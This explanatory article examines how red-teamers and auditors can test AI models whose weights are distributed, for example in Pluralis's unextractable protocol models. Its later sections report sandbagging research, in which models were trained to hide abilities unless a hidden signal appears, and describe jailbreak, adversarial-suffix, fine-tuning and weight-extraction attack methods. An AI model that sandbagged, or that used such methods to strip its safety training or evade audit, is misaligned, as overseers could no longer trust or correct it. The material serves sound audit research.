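# Auditing and interpreting an AI model whose weights no single party holds

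## What it means for no single party to hold a model's weights

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has all the weights and the architecture (the plan for how they combine) can run, alter or copy the model. An audit is an examination of a model by someone other than its developer, and the most thorough audits start from a full copy. Auditors can't always get one. A company may keep the weights to itself. In other designs, the weights are spread across many participants' computers or exist only in a scrambled form, so nobody could hand over a complete set even if they wanted to. How much of an ordinary audit is still possible depends on what the auditor has to do to the model and on who could assemble the full set of weights.

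### A model small enough to work by hand

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that is useful to an auditor. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer reads from that list and adds the result of its computation back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and the layers pass information to one another through it.

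This toy model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no". It leaves out attention, the part of a real layer that moves information between tokens.

1. The word "yes" enters as (1, 2).
2. Layer 1 has reading weights (1, 1), so it computes 1 + 2 = 3. Its writing weights are (2, 0), so it adds three times that, (6, 0). The stream is now (7, 2).
3. Layer 2 has reading weights (1, −3) and computes 7 − 6 = 1. Its writing weights are (0, 4), and the stream becomes (7, 6).
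4. The output weights turn this into a score of 7 for "yes" and 6 for "no", which the standard formula converts into probabilities of 73% and 27%.

Each layer also replaces a negative result with zero before writing to the stream. The toy model has sixteen weights: four for the two words, four in each layer and four at the output. These weights stay the same across prompts. The 3, the 1 and the successive values of the stream are activations, which exist only while the model processes an input. Large models have the same parts, but their residual streams can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

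A tester with a full copy can do much more than type in words. She can record the activations and overwrite them. If she replaces (7, 2) with (1, 2), cancelling what layer 1 wrote, layer 2 computes −5 and writes nothing, and "no" wins by 2 to 1. So layer 1's contribution was needed for the answer "yes". She can also take gradients, which measure how fast a result changes as one number changes. Raising the first number of (7, 2) by a small amount raises the score for "yes" by the same amount and the score for "no" by four times as much, so a rise of just over a third flips the answer. She can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her own examples, and she can read the weights directly.

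The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, which matters a lot when different people hold different layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour. For example, if the stream holds (7, 2) and layer 2 reads it with weights (1, −3), the layer computes 7 × 1 + 2 × (−3) = 1. A quarter turn changes the stream to (−2, 7) and the weights to (3, 1), and the layer still computes 1. Two copies of a model can therefore behave identically even though their internal numbers look very different.

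### Three kinds of work and what each one needs

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for ways to make a model fail, for example a prompt that gets it to ignore its safety training.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the computation inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks the usual procedure into three steps: decompose the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Individual neurons make poor units for this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Another approach is to choose a concept, such as dishonesty, and look for where the network represents it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the network's activations.

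Third-party evaluation is broader. An outside organisation measures what a model can do and tends to do, checks the developer's claims about it, and may use methods from both of the other fields.

| Operation | Red-teaming | Mechanistic interpretability | Third-party evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Hand-written attacks, automated search, attacks developed on another model | Supplies the inputs under study | Benchmarks and capability tests |
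| Read output probabilities | Steers a search towards a failure | Measures the effect of an internal change | Fewer repeat runs for the same precision; some scores require them |
| Read activations | Shows where to aim an internal attack | Essential for probes and decomposition | Evidence of knowledge that the answers do not reveal |
| Change activations | Attacks on the internal state | Tests whether a part causes a behaviour | Brings out capabilities that prompts miss |
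| Take gradients | Efficient search for adversarial prompts | Traces an output back to inputs and parts | Supports stronger attack-based tests |
| Fine-tune | Attempts to undo safety training | Seldom essential | A better upper estimate of dangerous capability |
| Inspect weights | Seldom essential | Traces connections between layers directly | Seldom essential |

Black-box access covers only the first row, where the tester sends inputs and sees outputs. White-box access, in the broad sense, also lets the tester read or change activations, gradients or weights. Grey-box access falls between the two, and writers define it differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient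 for Rigorous AI Audits*, count all fine-tuning as white-box.

Casper and colleagues also define "de facto white-box" access, which matters more here than the levels of grey-box access. It lets a tester run any procedure on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. In their comparison of audit techniques, it allows every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test that full white-box access allows. If this holds up in practice, an auditor can do nearly all of the work in the table without possessing the model, but somebody has to run the procedures for her.

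### Who could put the model back together

People use "nobody has the weights" loosely, for at least four different arrangements.

In the most common arrangement, a single company has every weight and the auditor has none. The company has nothing to reassemble, while an outsider would have to steal the file or infer the weights from what the company lets her see. Almost everything known about outside testing of closed models comes from this arrangement, and much of that testing is shallow. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Access has since deepened at some companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates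 AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

A second possibility is to divide the model among participants by layers. If the toy model is cut between its two layers, one participant holds the first eight weights, another holds the last eight, and only the pair (7, 2) passes between them. Each block of consecutive layers is called a pipeline stage. The participants could rebuild the model by pooling their stages, and a single patient participant might be able to as well. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names, collecting a different stage each time. If the attacker runs a fraction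 *p* of the computers, and the network keeps *R* copies of each of *S* stages, the chance of having collected every stage after *T* time steps is roughly (*pRT*)^*S*. With a thousandth of the computers and ten copies of each stage, the attack becomes a serious danger after about a hundred steps, and training takes far more than that. An unextractable model prevents this attack by altering the stages over time so that stages from different dates do not fit together, but participants who together held every stage at the same moment could still combine them.

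Secret sharing splits each individual weight into several random-looking numbers on different machines, so a weight of 4 might be stored as 731 on one machine and −727 on another. A pipeline participant can read the weights in her own layers, but someone who holds only one set of secret shares can't read any of the weights. To rebuild the model, a minimum number of holders, set by the scheme, would have to collude.

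The fourth arrangement relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is protected hardware that encrypts the data it processes. The weights do come together in usable form, but only inside the protected chip. To take them out, someone would have to defeat the hardware or get it to accept a program that releases them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) discusses model splitting, secret sharing and TEEs as three routes to shared control of a model. It describes the TEE route as hypothetical so far and calls for demonstrations.

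Whether any single party holds a model's weights depends on whether another copy exists. A company that splits its model into secret shares, or loads it into a TEE, but keeps the original on its own servers still holds the weights. It has usefully protected the model from the auditor, and it can still answer her questions, repair the model or change its mind about access. When the shares or the sealed chip contain the only copy, no one is in that position. The auditor still has the needs listed in the table, such as gradients, but there may be no one who can grant access as a single company would. Employee-like access, for example, requires an employer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to staff. A model trained by many strangers has participants and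 a protocol, but possibly no staff who made the decisions.

### Three ways to let a tester in

Structured access means that the tester queries the model through a controlled channel and never receives the weights. The queries can be ordinary prompts or programs that read activations or take gradients, which the holder runs for the tester. This is the nearest route to de facto white-box access and needs no exotic technology, but the holder can usually watch what the tester does. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, stress that evaluators also have secrets to protect, because test questions lose their value if they end up in training data, and a developer who knows the scoring method can tune a model to it.

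A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets one party supply a model and another supply tests, and it releases only the agreed results. Before sending anything, each party can use attestation, a signed statement of which software the hardware has loaded, to check how its model or tests will be handled. Both parties have to trust the hardware's maker.

Secure multi-party computation, or MPC, aims for similar privacy through cryptography. Several parties jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs, so the weights can stay in secret shares and the tester's questions can stay private. This requires trusting that the parties will not collude, rather than trusting a chip maker. It is also slower. Reuel and colleagues cite slowdowns of about a hundredfold for deep learning on encrypted data.

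### More access, more risk of a copy

All three routes face the same conflict between auditing a model and protecting it from being copied. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the general point that, leaving aside resource constraints, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer she is to being able to reproduce the system. Withholding the weights does not by itself prevent this.

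In the toy model, a tester who may read every activation but no weights can still work out all of layer 2's weights. She sees that layer 2 computed 1 and then added (0, 4) to the stream. Dividing (0, 4) by 1 gives her the layer's writing weights. For the reading weights she needs two prompts that produce different streams, which give her two equations in two unknowns. The same algebra works on a large matrix. One that takes in 4,096 numbers needs roughly 4,096 independent readings, and since each token supplies one, several pages of text could be enough. This assumes she has exact numbers from immediately before and after the matrix. Readings of the residual stream at the boundaries between stages reveal less, because a lot of non-linear computation happens between one boundary and the next. How much a tester can reconstruct therefore depends heavily on which activations she may see. Casper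 and colleagues similarly argue that in real audits, handing over a few weights is probably harmless, while handing over the products of weights and activations may allow reconstruction, so a ban on sharing weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient".

Even output probabilities have leaked part of a commercial model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the fact that a model's last layer expands a short internal list, perhaps 4,096 numbers, into one score for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the internal list has entries, however many prompts one sends. Counting those directions gives the width of the model, and a standard matrix decomposition then yields the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. The commercial services returned only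 a few probabilities per query, so the researchers first reconstructed the full lists by adjusting the scores of chosen tokens. They extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that doing the same for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, so this exact attack no longer works. It also recovered only one layer. Older methods recover entire networks, and Carlini and colleagues cite one that copied small two-layer networks almost bit for bit from their gradients, but they found that none of these methods scaled to production language models. This is somewhat reassuring about exposing outputs, but less so about exposing activations and gradients, which give an attacker much more information. Distributing the weights does not prevent this kind of attack, because it uses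 only the model's final outputs, which are the same no matter who holds the last layer.

Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can likely contain the risk with controlled interfaces, on-site work, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements, as other industries do. Most of those safeguards depend on an owner who can write the contract, run the building and sue, and a model that nobody holds may have no such owner. Reconstruction would also do more harm, because the tester would be making the first complete copy of the model rather than a second copy of one that a company already holds. In the scheme of Long and colleagues, participants recover their training costs only as long as the model is unavailable anywhere else, so a complete copy would stop them from recovering those costs.

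## How a model is trained and served so that nobody can assemble it

Recovering training costs is also the main reason to build such a model. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, argued that volunteers will probably never gather enough hardware to train the largest models. Meta used 16,000 high-end processors for its biggest Llama 3 model, and few people lend hardware on that scale for nothing. If contributors are paid a fixed rate, somebody has to raise the money in advance, and contributors who earn the same whether or not the model is any good have a reason to cut corners.

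Long proposes instead to pay contributors with a share of the model. Users buy a single-use credential to query it, and the money goes to the people who trained it, in proportion to what they contributed. They would lose that income if a participant obtained all the weights and opened a rival service without having paid for the training. Long founded Pluralis Research to pursue this idea, and Weiss (2025) reported its funding in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*.

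One objection is that a model nobody can download is not open source. Long replies that an open training process reveals more about a model's behaviour than the weights do, because outsiders can check that nobody poisoned the model. That is a fair point about poisoning, but an open process is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the training produced. Even developers who know all their own data and code have to test their models to find out.

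### Why splitting by layers is not enough

Most collaborative training gives each participant a full copy of the model, as Long and colleagues note, so the weights can't be kept secret from participants. In pipeline sharding, each participant gets only one stage of the model. To train on a piece of text, a participant with the first stage turns the tokens into a residual stream and sends it to a participant with the second. This continues until the last stage predicts the next token and measures the error. Gradients then pass back along the same route, and each participant uses them to update their own layers. Nobody needs to see the weights of another stage. Serving the finished model uses only the forward pass. Several participants hold copies of each stage, so the model survives when one of them leaves.

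Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides models in the same way to run them on volunteers' machines. Long and colleagues cite speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model. They also point out that nothing in Petals stops a participant from collecting the pieces. This matters little for Petals because its volunteers typically host models that anyone can download.

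An attacker who keeps rejoining under new names is a serious threat to a model whose value depends on secrecy. The earlier estimate of that attacker's chance of success, (*pRT*)^*S*, is an approximation. If the network assigns computers to stages at random, an attacker with a fraction *p* of the computers misses all *R* copies of a given stage for *T* steps with probability (1 − *p*)^(*RT*). The attacker's chance of collecting all *S* stages is therefore [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*RT*)]^*S*.

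With *p* = 0.001, *R* = 10, *S* = 8 and *T* = 100, the full formula gives a 2.6% chance of success. The chance rises to about two in three after 300 steps and 99.96% after 1,000. The short formula, which is accurate only when *pRT* is small, gives 100% after just 100 steps.

### Transforms that cancel out

Long and colleagues presented a method at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025 that keeps changing the weights without changing what the model computes. They call the result an Unextractable Protocol Model. The method works as follows at each boundary between two stages.

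1. The participant before the boundary draws a random invertible matrix *T*, meaning one that another matrix, *T*⁻¹, can undo.
2. She multiplies the last weight matrix of her stage, *V*, by *T*. She sends the pair of matrices to the participant after the boundary, who multiplies the first weight matrix of the next stage, *U*, by *T*⁻¹.
3. Both delete *T* and *T*⁻¹. Some time later they repeat the procedure with a new matrix, on top of the old one.

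The stream that crosses the boundary now looks different, but *VT* followed by *T*⁻¹*U* has the same effect as *V* followed by *U*. The table below shows two rounds with 2-by-2 matrices. The numbers (1, 2) arrive at *V*, and the pair that first crosses the boundary is (7, 2), as in the toy model. The first transform, *T*₁, is a quarter turn with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second, *T*₂, has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and swaps the two numbers.

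| Weights in use | Rows of *V* | Crosses the boundary | Rows of *U* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (3, 1) | (7, 2) | (1, 2), (−3, 1) | (1, 16) |
| After *T*₁ | (0, 1), (−1, 3) | (−2, 7) | (3, −1), (1, 2) | (1, 16) |
| After *T*₂ | (1, 0), (3, −1) | (7, −2) | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (1, 16) |
| Original *V*, latest *U* | (1, 0), (3, 1) | (7, 2) | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (13, 12) |

In the last row, an attacker trying to make the old *V* fit the new *U* needs the product *T*₁*T*₂, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. Whoever had the second stage during the latest round received *T*₂, but both participants had already deleted *T*₁. A rotation in two dimensions would be easy to guess, but in a model with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, a random rotation is specified by about 2.1 million independent numbers.

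An attacker who holds two shards taken only one round apart already has everything needed to connect them. New computers must therefore wait two rounds before receiving a stage, and a computer that has a stage keeps it.

Real transformers complicate the procedure because a layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The skip connection, which carries the stream past the layer, receives it in one set of coordinates and has to output it in another. Long and colleagues therefore put an extra matrix on the skip connection. It starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and then absorbs the transforms from both sides.

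Skip connections make the scheme stronger. Without them, an attacker could collect a matching pair of stages 1 and 2 in one week and a matching pair of stages 2 and 3 in another, and use a different part of stage 2 from each. With them, some weights in stage 2 depend on both of its boundaries, so the attacker can no longer take the two parts from different weeks.

Normalisation needs another adjustment. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root mean square (about 5.1 for the pair (7, 2)) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but other transforms do, and the learned weights apply only in the original coordinates. Long and colleagues merge the learned weights into the next matrix. They also measure the stream's length using another matrix, which cancels the accumulated transforms. This matrix starts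 as a random rotation so that it doesn't reveal the transforms.

Any invertible matrix would cancel out in exact arithmetic, but computers round. Long and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the stream without stretching it. Their bound on the rounding error then grows in proportion to the number of transforms, rather than exponentially, as it does with matrices that stretch some directions more than others. Orthogonal matrices are also easy to invert, and they can be drawn uniformly at random, so that no guess is more likely to be right than another. However, they preserve the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches in different directions. This may help someone recognise a model whose weights keep changing.

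### The odds of collecting a working set

An attacker now has to collect all the stages within three consecutive rounds, because participants can bridge one round on either side of the middle one. There are *T* − 2 such windows, and the chance of collecting a given stage in each is roughly 3*pR*, so the overall chance is about (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S*. With the same numbers as before, that is 98 × 0.03^8, or about 6 in 100 billion. The percentages and odds in this table come from the full formulas, for *p* = 0.001, *R* = 10 and *S* = 8.

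| Arrangement | Approximate formula | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transforms | (*pRT*)^*S* | 2.6% | Practically certain |
| Transforms, no skip connections | [(*T* − 2)(3*pR*)²]^(*S* − 1) | 3 in 100 million | 99.9% |
| Transforms and skip connections | (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S* | 6 in 100 billion | 6 in a billion |

Long and colleagues use one round every 30 seconds in their cost estimates. At that rate, 10,000 rounds take three and a half days, and the chance in the bottom row stays below one in a million even over a full year.

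These figures depend heavily on the attacker's share of the network. With 1% of the computers instead of 0.1%, the chance in the bottom row rises to more than four in five within a month. The formula probably overstates the danger in this case because it reassigns every computer at every round. In the actual design, computers stay in the same places, and the attacker would need at least eight of them in the right places at the same time.

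On another point, the formula looks too optimistic, because Long and colleagues count only the transforms that a participant receives while taking part. A finished model's underlying weights do not change while it is being served, so anyone who has held the same stage twice can compare the two copies and work out the transform between them. In the example above, the inverse of the original *V* times the latest *V* has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which is exactly *T*₁*T*₂. An attacker who held stages 1 and 2 together in March, and stages 2 and 3 together in April, could therefore join all three despite the skip connections. Because overlapping pairs would be enough, the odds are much closer to the middle row of the table. The comparison would be less exact during training, which itself changes the weights.

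The first of two other attacks that Long and colleagues analyse uses activations. If the same input passes through the model on two dates, the two sets of activations at a boundary differ only by the bridge matrix, and an attacker with enough of these pairs can solve for it with very little computation. They consider this impractical because the network sends varied inputs to random copies of each stage. An attacker could try to force a match by sending the same made-up activations from an earlier stage on both dates, and they propose to detect this by comparing each participant's output with that of other copies. An auditor who repeats the same prompts on different dates and records the activations would also produce matching pairs.

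The second attack is to train the mismatched stages until they work together. Long and colleagues scrambled the billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B so that no two neighbouring layers fitted together. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 60,000, about the same as that of a model with random weights. They then fine-tuned it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Getting back to a perplexity of 20, close to the original model's, took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and getting to 17 took roughly 80%.

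If those percentages held for large models, the attack would be impractical for most coalitions. Two things could make it easier. The experiment treated every layer as a separate stage, while a real network might put four or six layers in each stage, leaving far fewer boundaries to repair. An attacker could also freeze the stolen weights and train only the missing bridge at each boundary, which has about 4 million entries for this model, whereas the reported experiments fine-tuned the stitched weights themselves.

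### What the transforms cost

To check that the model's outputs stay the same, Long and colleagues applied 10,000 rounds of transforms to Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity changed by less than 0.01 and the output probabilities hardly changed. In the 16-bit formats that people often use to save memory, errors eventually made the models unusable. They fixed this by keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, applying each transform to that copy, and then rounding it for use. A model transformed every 30 seconds would go through about a million rounds in a year, a hundred times as many as in the test. Their error analysis suggests that the high-precision copy would still be accurate enough.

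Long and colleagues estimate that serving Llama-3.2-1B with a transform every 30 seconds adds about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use. They also estimate that a round takes 0.05 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating a random orthogonal matrix. That is only 0.17% of 30 seconds, while a 3% delay would be 0.9 seconds, about eighteen times as long. The most likely explanation is that 0.05 seconds is the time for one layer. The model has 16 layers, and if they take turns the total is 0.8 seconds, or 2.7%. Long and colleagues do not give this step, and the delay would be shorter if the layers worked in parallel.

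A transform for this model contains half as many numbers as the activations from a single batch in the test, so sending one every 30 seconds adds very little traffic. The extra memory holds four additional matrices per layer, two for the skip connections and two for normalisation.

The training experiments used three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, and applied a new transform after every half a million tokens. With orthogonal transforms, the final losses (the average prediction error, where lower is better) were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17, compared with 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without transforms. Matrices that stretched the stream even moderately did worse, raising the smallest model's loss to 3.66. Applying a transform every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use.

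These results depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Long and colleagues used Muon, which keeps a running average of past gradients that they can rotate along with the weights. The more common AdamW also keeps an average of squared gradients, and squaring removes their signs. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squares, but after a 45° rotation the squares are (0, 2) for the first and (2, 0) for the second. Nobody can calculate the rotated average from the stored one, so the method as it stands does not work with AdamW.

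All of these experiments ran on single machines that simulated a network, and the largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters. Long and colleagues did not test attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of real hardware. They also assume that most participants are honest and that the network can verify each participant's work, which is itself a difficult problem.

In their broader impact statement, they write that the design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, that this rules out safety evaluations, and that the design could help people host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". As remedies, they suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model together and that the network publish its metrics continuously, but they do not explain how either would work.

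The admission probably goes too far on evaluation. Outsiders can still send prompts to the model, and the participants could, if persuaded, together run most of the procedures an auditor might ask for. They could also be persuaded to switch the model off, which would require everyone holding a copy of at least one particular stage to stop running it.

### What Pluralis runs today

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* names Pluralis among the companies that have trained models at scale over the internet. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs. The first, Node0-7.5B, ended in September 2025 after 36.6 billion tokens and used more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors, by the company's count. Pluralis-8B was trained on about 500 billion tokens in May and June 2026. Pluralis-13B, a shorter test of a new architecture, followed in September 2026.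 The company says open runs are continuing.

None of these runs appears to have used the transforms. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B in detail and mentions unextractable models only as an extension of the system. Pluralis also leaves the published method out of its list of the research behind Agora, its training system. It trained Pluralis-8B with AdamW, which the method does not support. That obstacle may be temporary, since the company has published newer research on training with Muon.

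Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights of a model trained with Agora. For Pluralis-8B, that was true of the outside contributors but not of Pluralis, which trained the first 5,000 steps entirely on its own machines. After opening the run to the public, the company alone ran the first and last of the seven stages and kept at least four machines in each of the five stages between. Its machines also saved the state of the model to cloud storage every 500 steps. Early in the public phase, a Pluralis dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power. Pluralis could have assembled the whole model at any time, so an auditor could have asked it for a full copy.

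The contributors could not have assembled the whole model, because the five stages open to them contained only 20 of its 32 layers. Nothing in the published design would have stopped them from collecting those 20. Of the 208 outside clients that were admitted, 106 returned at least once, and an admission server assigned each arrival to whichever stage needed help. If those assignments had been random, a contributor would have needed about eleven admissions on average to be assigned to all five stages. Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora lists protection against hostile participants as future work.

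Transforms alone would have offered limited protection in a network of this size. Long and colleagues suggest keeping 3*pR* below about 0.2. The five middle stages of Pluralis-8B ran on about 80 machines, 16 per stage, so a contributor with a single machine brought the figure to 0.6. The method needs a much larger network, or more stages with fewer copies of each.

The trainers in Pluralis-8B also offered a convenient place to observe the model. These separate programs held no weights, but they passed the activations from each stage to the next and so handled everything that crossed a boundary. In Pluralis-13B, the company connected participants directly, which removed this observation point.

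## What red-teamers lose when they can only send prompts

A tester who cannot observe the inside of a model can still send it prompts, because any model that serves users takes in text and returns text. This is true whether one company holds the weights, strangers each hold one stage of the model, or the weights exist only as secret shares. The transforms in an unextractable model don't prevent prompting either.

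### What still works on any model

A red-teamer starts with a failure to look for, such as help with a crime or a lie about what the model has just done. She writes prompts that might cause it, reads the answers and revises the prompts. Automated tools do this on a larger scale. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, uses one language model to expand a short instruction into a long conversation with the model under test, then scores the transcript. Capability benchmarks need only prompts and a way to mark the answers.

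In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that every system the institute (AISI) had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

Because models choose their words partly at random, one good answer proves little, so testers ask the same thing many times. After *n* answers without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 answers, that limit is one in a thousand, and a service that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users send, so it doesn't cover a failure that needs an unusual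 trigger.

All this takes many queries, and Charnock and colleagues warn that ordinary rate limits can prevent statistically significant results. A split model may also be slow. Petals reached 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that speed, generating 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take almost three days if done one at a time, though a network can work on several at once. Company deadlines can also limit testing. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers have no such deadline when a network serves its model to everyone, but they are then testing it after release.

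Testers also need a version of the model without its filters or trained refusals. Companies often run separate programs that filter out dangerous prompts or answers, and train the model itself to refuse. Both can hide what a model is able to do, so Charnock and colleagues suggest switching off the filters and querying a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. In a split model, whoever handles the text entering and leaving the model could switch off a filter for one tester. Removing the refusals takes a retrained copy, because they are in the weights.

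An evaluator has a harder time keeping her questions private when the model is split among strangers, who may change from day to day, than when one company runs it. In a pipeline, the participant with the first stage sees every prompt as plain tokens, and the participant with the last stage sees every answer. Unless she uses protected hardware or secret sharing, she should assume that any question she sends through the network has leaked.

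### What gradients and activations add

With prompts alone, a tester searches largely by trial and error. Suppose she wants to find 20 tokens that make a model fail when she adds them to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every possible change to a single token takes a million runs. A single backward pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of each change, so she can test just the few hundred most promising.

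Casper and colleagues point out that gradient-based searches also find different failures. They often produce gibberish-looking strings that a person writing in ordinary language would be very unlikely to try. Testers who can only send prompts can partly make up for this by running the search on an open model and sending the results to the closed one. This method produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were leading models at the time.

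Computing gradients does not change the weights, so it needs no modified copy. But participants who serve a split model normally run only the forward pass, and each stage the gradient passes through needs a holder willing to run the backward pass as well. Training uses the same backward pass, which also works with the transforms.

Testers can also read activations without modifying a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A tester who can only send prompts has to collect examples in which the model treats conservative and liberal users alike. With access to activations, she can train a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to either group, although the probe may be too weak.

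Testers can also attack the activations directly. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way, because activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do. A model that behaves well even under such attacks is more likely to withstand hostile prompts. Most of the evidence they cite comes from image models. In a pipeline, the participant at a boundary could add the tester's changes to the residual stream as it passes, without changing any weights.

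### Fine-tuning needs a changed copy

Safety training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing its ability to carry them out. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training. A model may also hide an ability by giving plausible wrong answers, a behavior called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained two models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both. They caution that full performance may be harder to restore in models that sandbag for their own reasons.

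Fine-tuning may help with other hidden behaviour too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours without the tester knowing what triggers them. The experiments were in controlled settings, and the method still needs comparison with other ways of auditing.

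In a company, an engineer can copy the model's weights and train the copy. In a pipeline, at least one holder of each stage would have to set aside a copy of her layers, and the group would then train these copies together on the tester's examples while the original keeps serving users.

The holders might not need a full second copy of the model for fine-tuning. In low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts small extra matrices beside them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, this typically adds about 131,000 weights, less than 1%. The holders could apply these additions only to the tester's queries. In an unextractable model, they would have to update the extra matrices along with the original weights at every transform.

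The harder part is getting people to agree. Suppose each of *S* stages has *R* holders, who each agree independently with probability *a*. The chance that every stage has at least one willing holder is [1 − (1 − *a*)^*R*]^*S*. With eight stages and ten holders per stage, this chance is 99% when *a* is 0.5, 80% when *a* is 0.3, and 3% when *a* is 0.1.

In practice, the decisions would not be independent. People who earn a share of the model's income all lose money if an audit finds something alarming, so they might all refuse to cooperate for the same reason. A network could avoid this by making cooperation with audits a condition of joining, but it would have to set that condition before training begins.

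A narrower kind of fine-tuning, which trains only the last stage, needs just one volunteer, the participant who holds that stage. That participant needs the tester's correct answers and the incoming activations, which ordinary queries already supply. Training an earlier stage also requires every later stage to send gradients back. It is an open question whether changing only the last stage would uncover a hidden ability. If it would, one participant could also remove some of the safety training without asking anyone.

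A changed copy creates its own risks. If its holders stop applying the transforms while they test, its stages stay compatible, and an attacker who joins the test group can collect them one at a time. The copy may also be more dangerous than the original, because its training was meant to remove refusals. The holders would need to keep applying the transforms, restrict who takes part and delete the copy afterwards, but nobody can easily confirm that strangers have deleted it.

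Who can permit fine-tuning depends on how the weights are held. If they are split into secret shares, as many holders must consent as for any other computation. If they are kept in protected hardware, the software approved to run on it would have to include fine-tuning.

### Does better access find more?

By January 2024, the known outside audits of leading closed models had relied on prompts and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that month that a model has too many possible inputs to test, so prompts can reveal failures but can't rule them out. The results also depend on what the auditor thinks to ask, and a developer who knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Google told the European Union in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on performance than access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues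 called unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a more moderate position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It adds that black-box tests work on any kind of model and show how the system would really behave. A stronger version of this reply is that good black-box testing finds most of the faults that matter in practice. In 2024 there was little evidence for or against this claim. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) complained in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that discussions of access rested mostly on theoretical risks and benefits.

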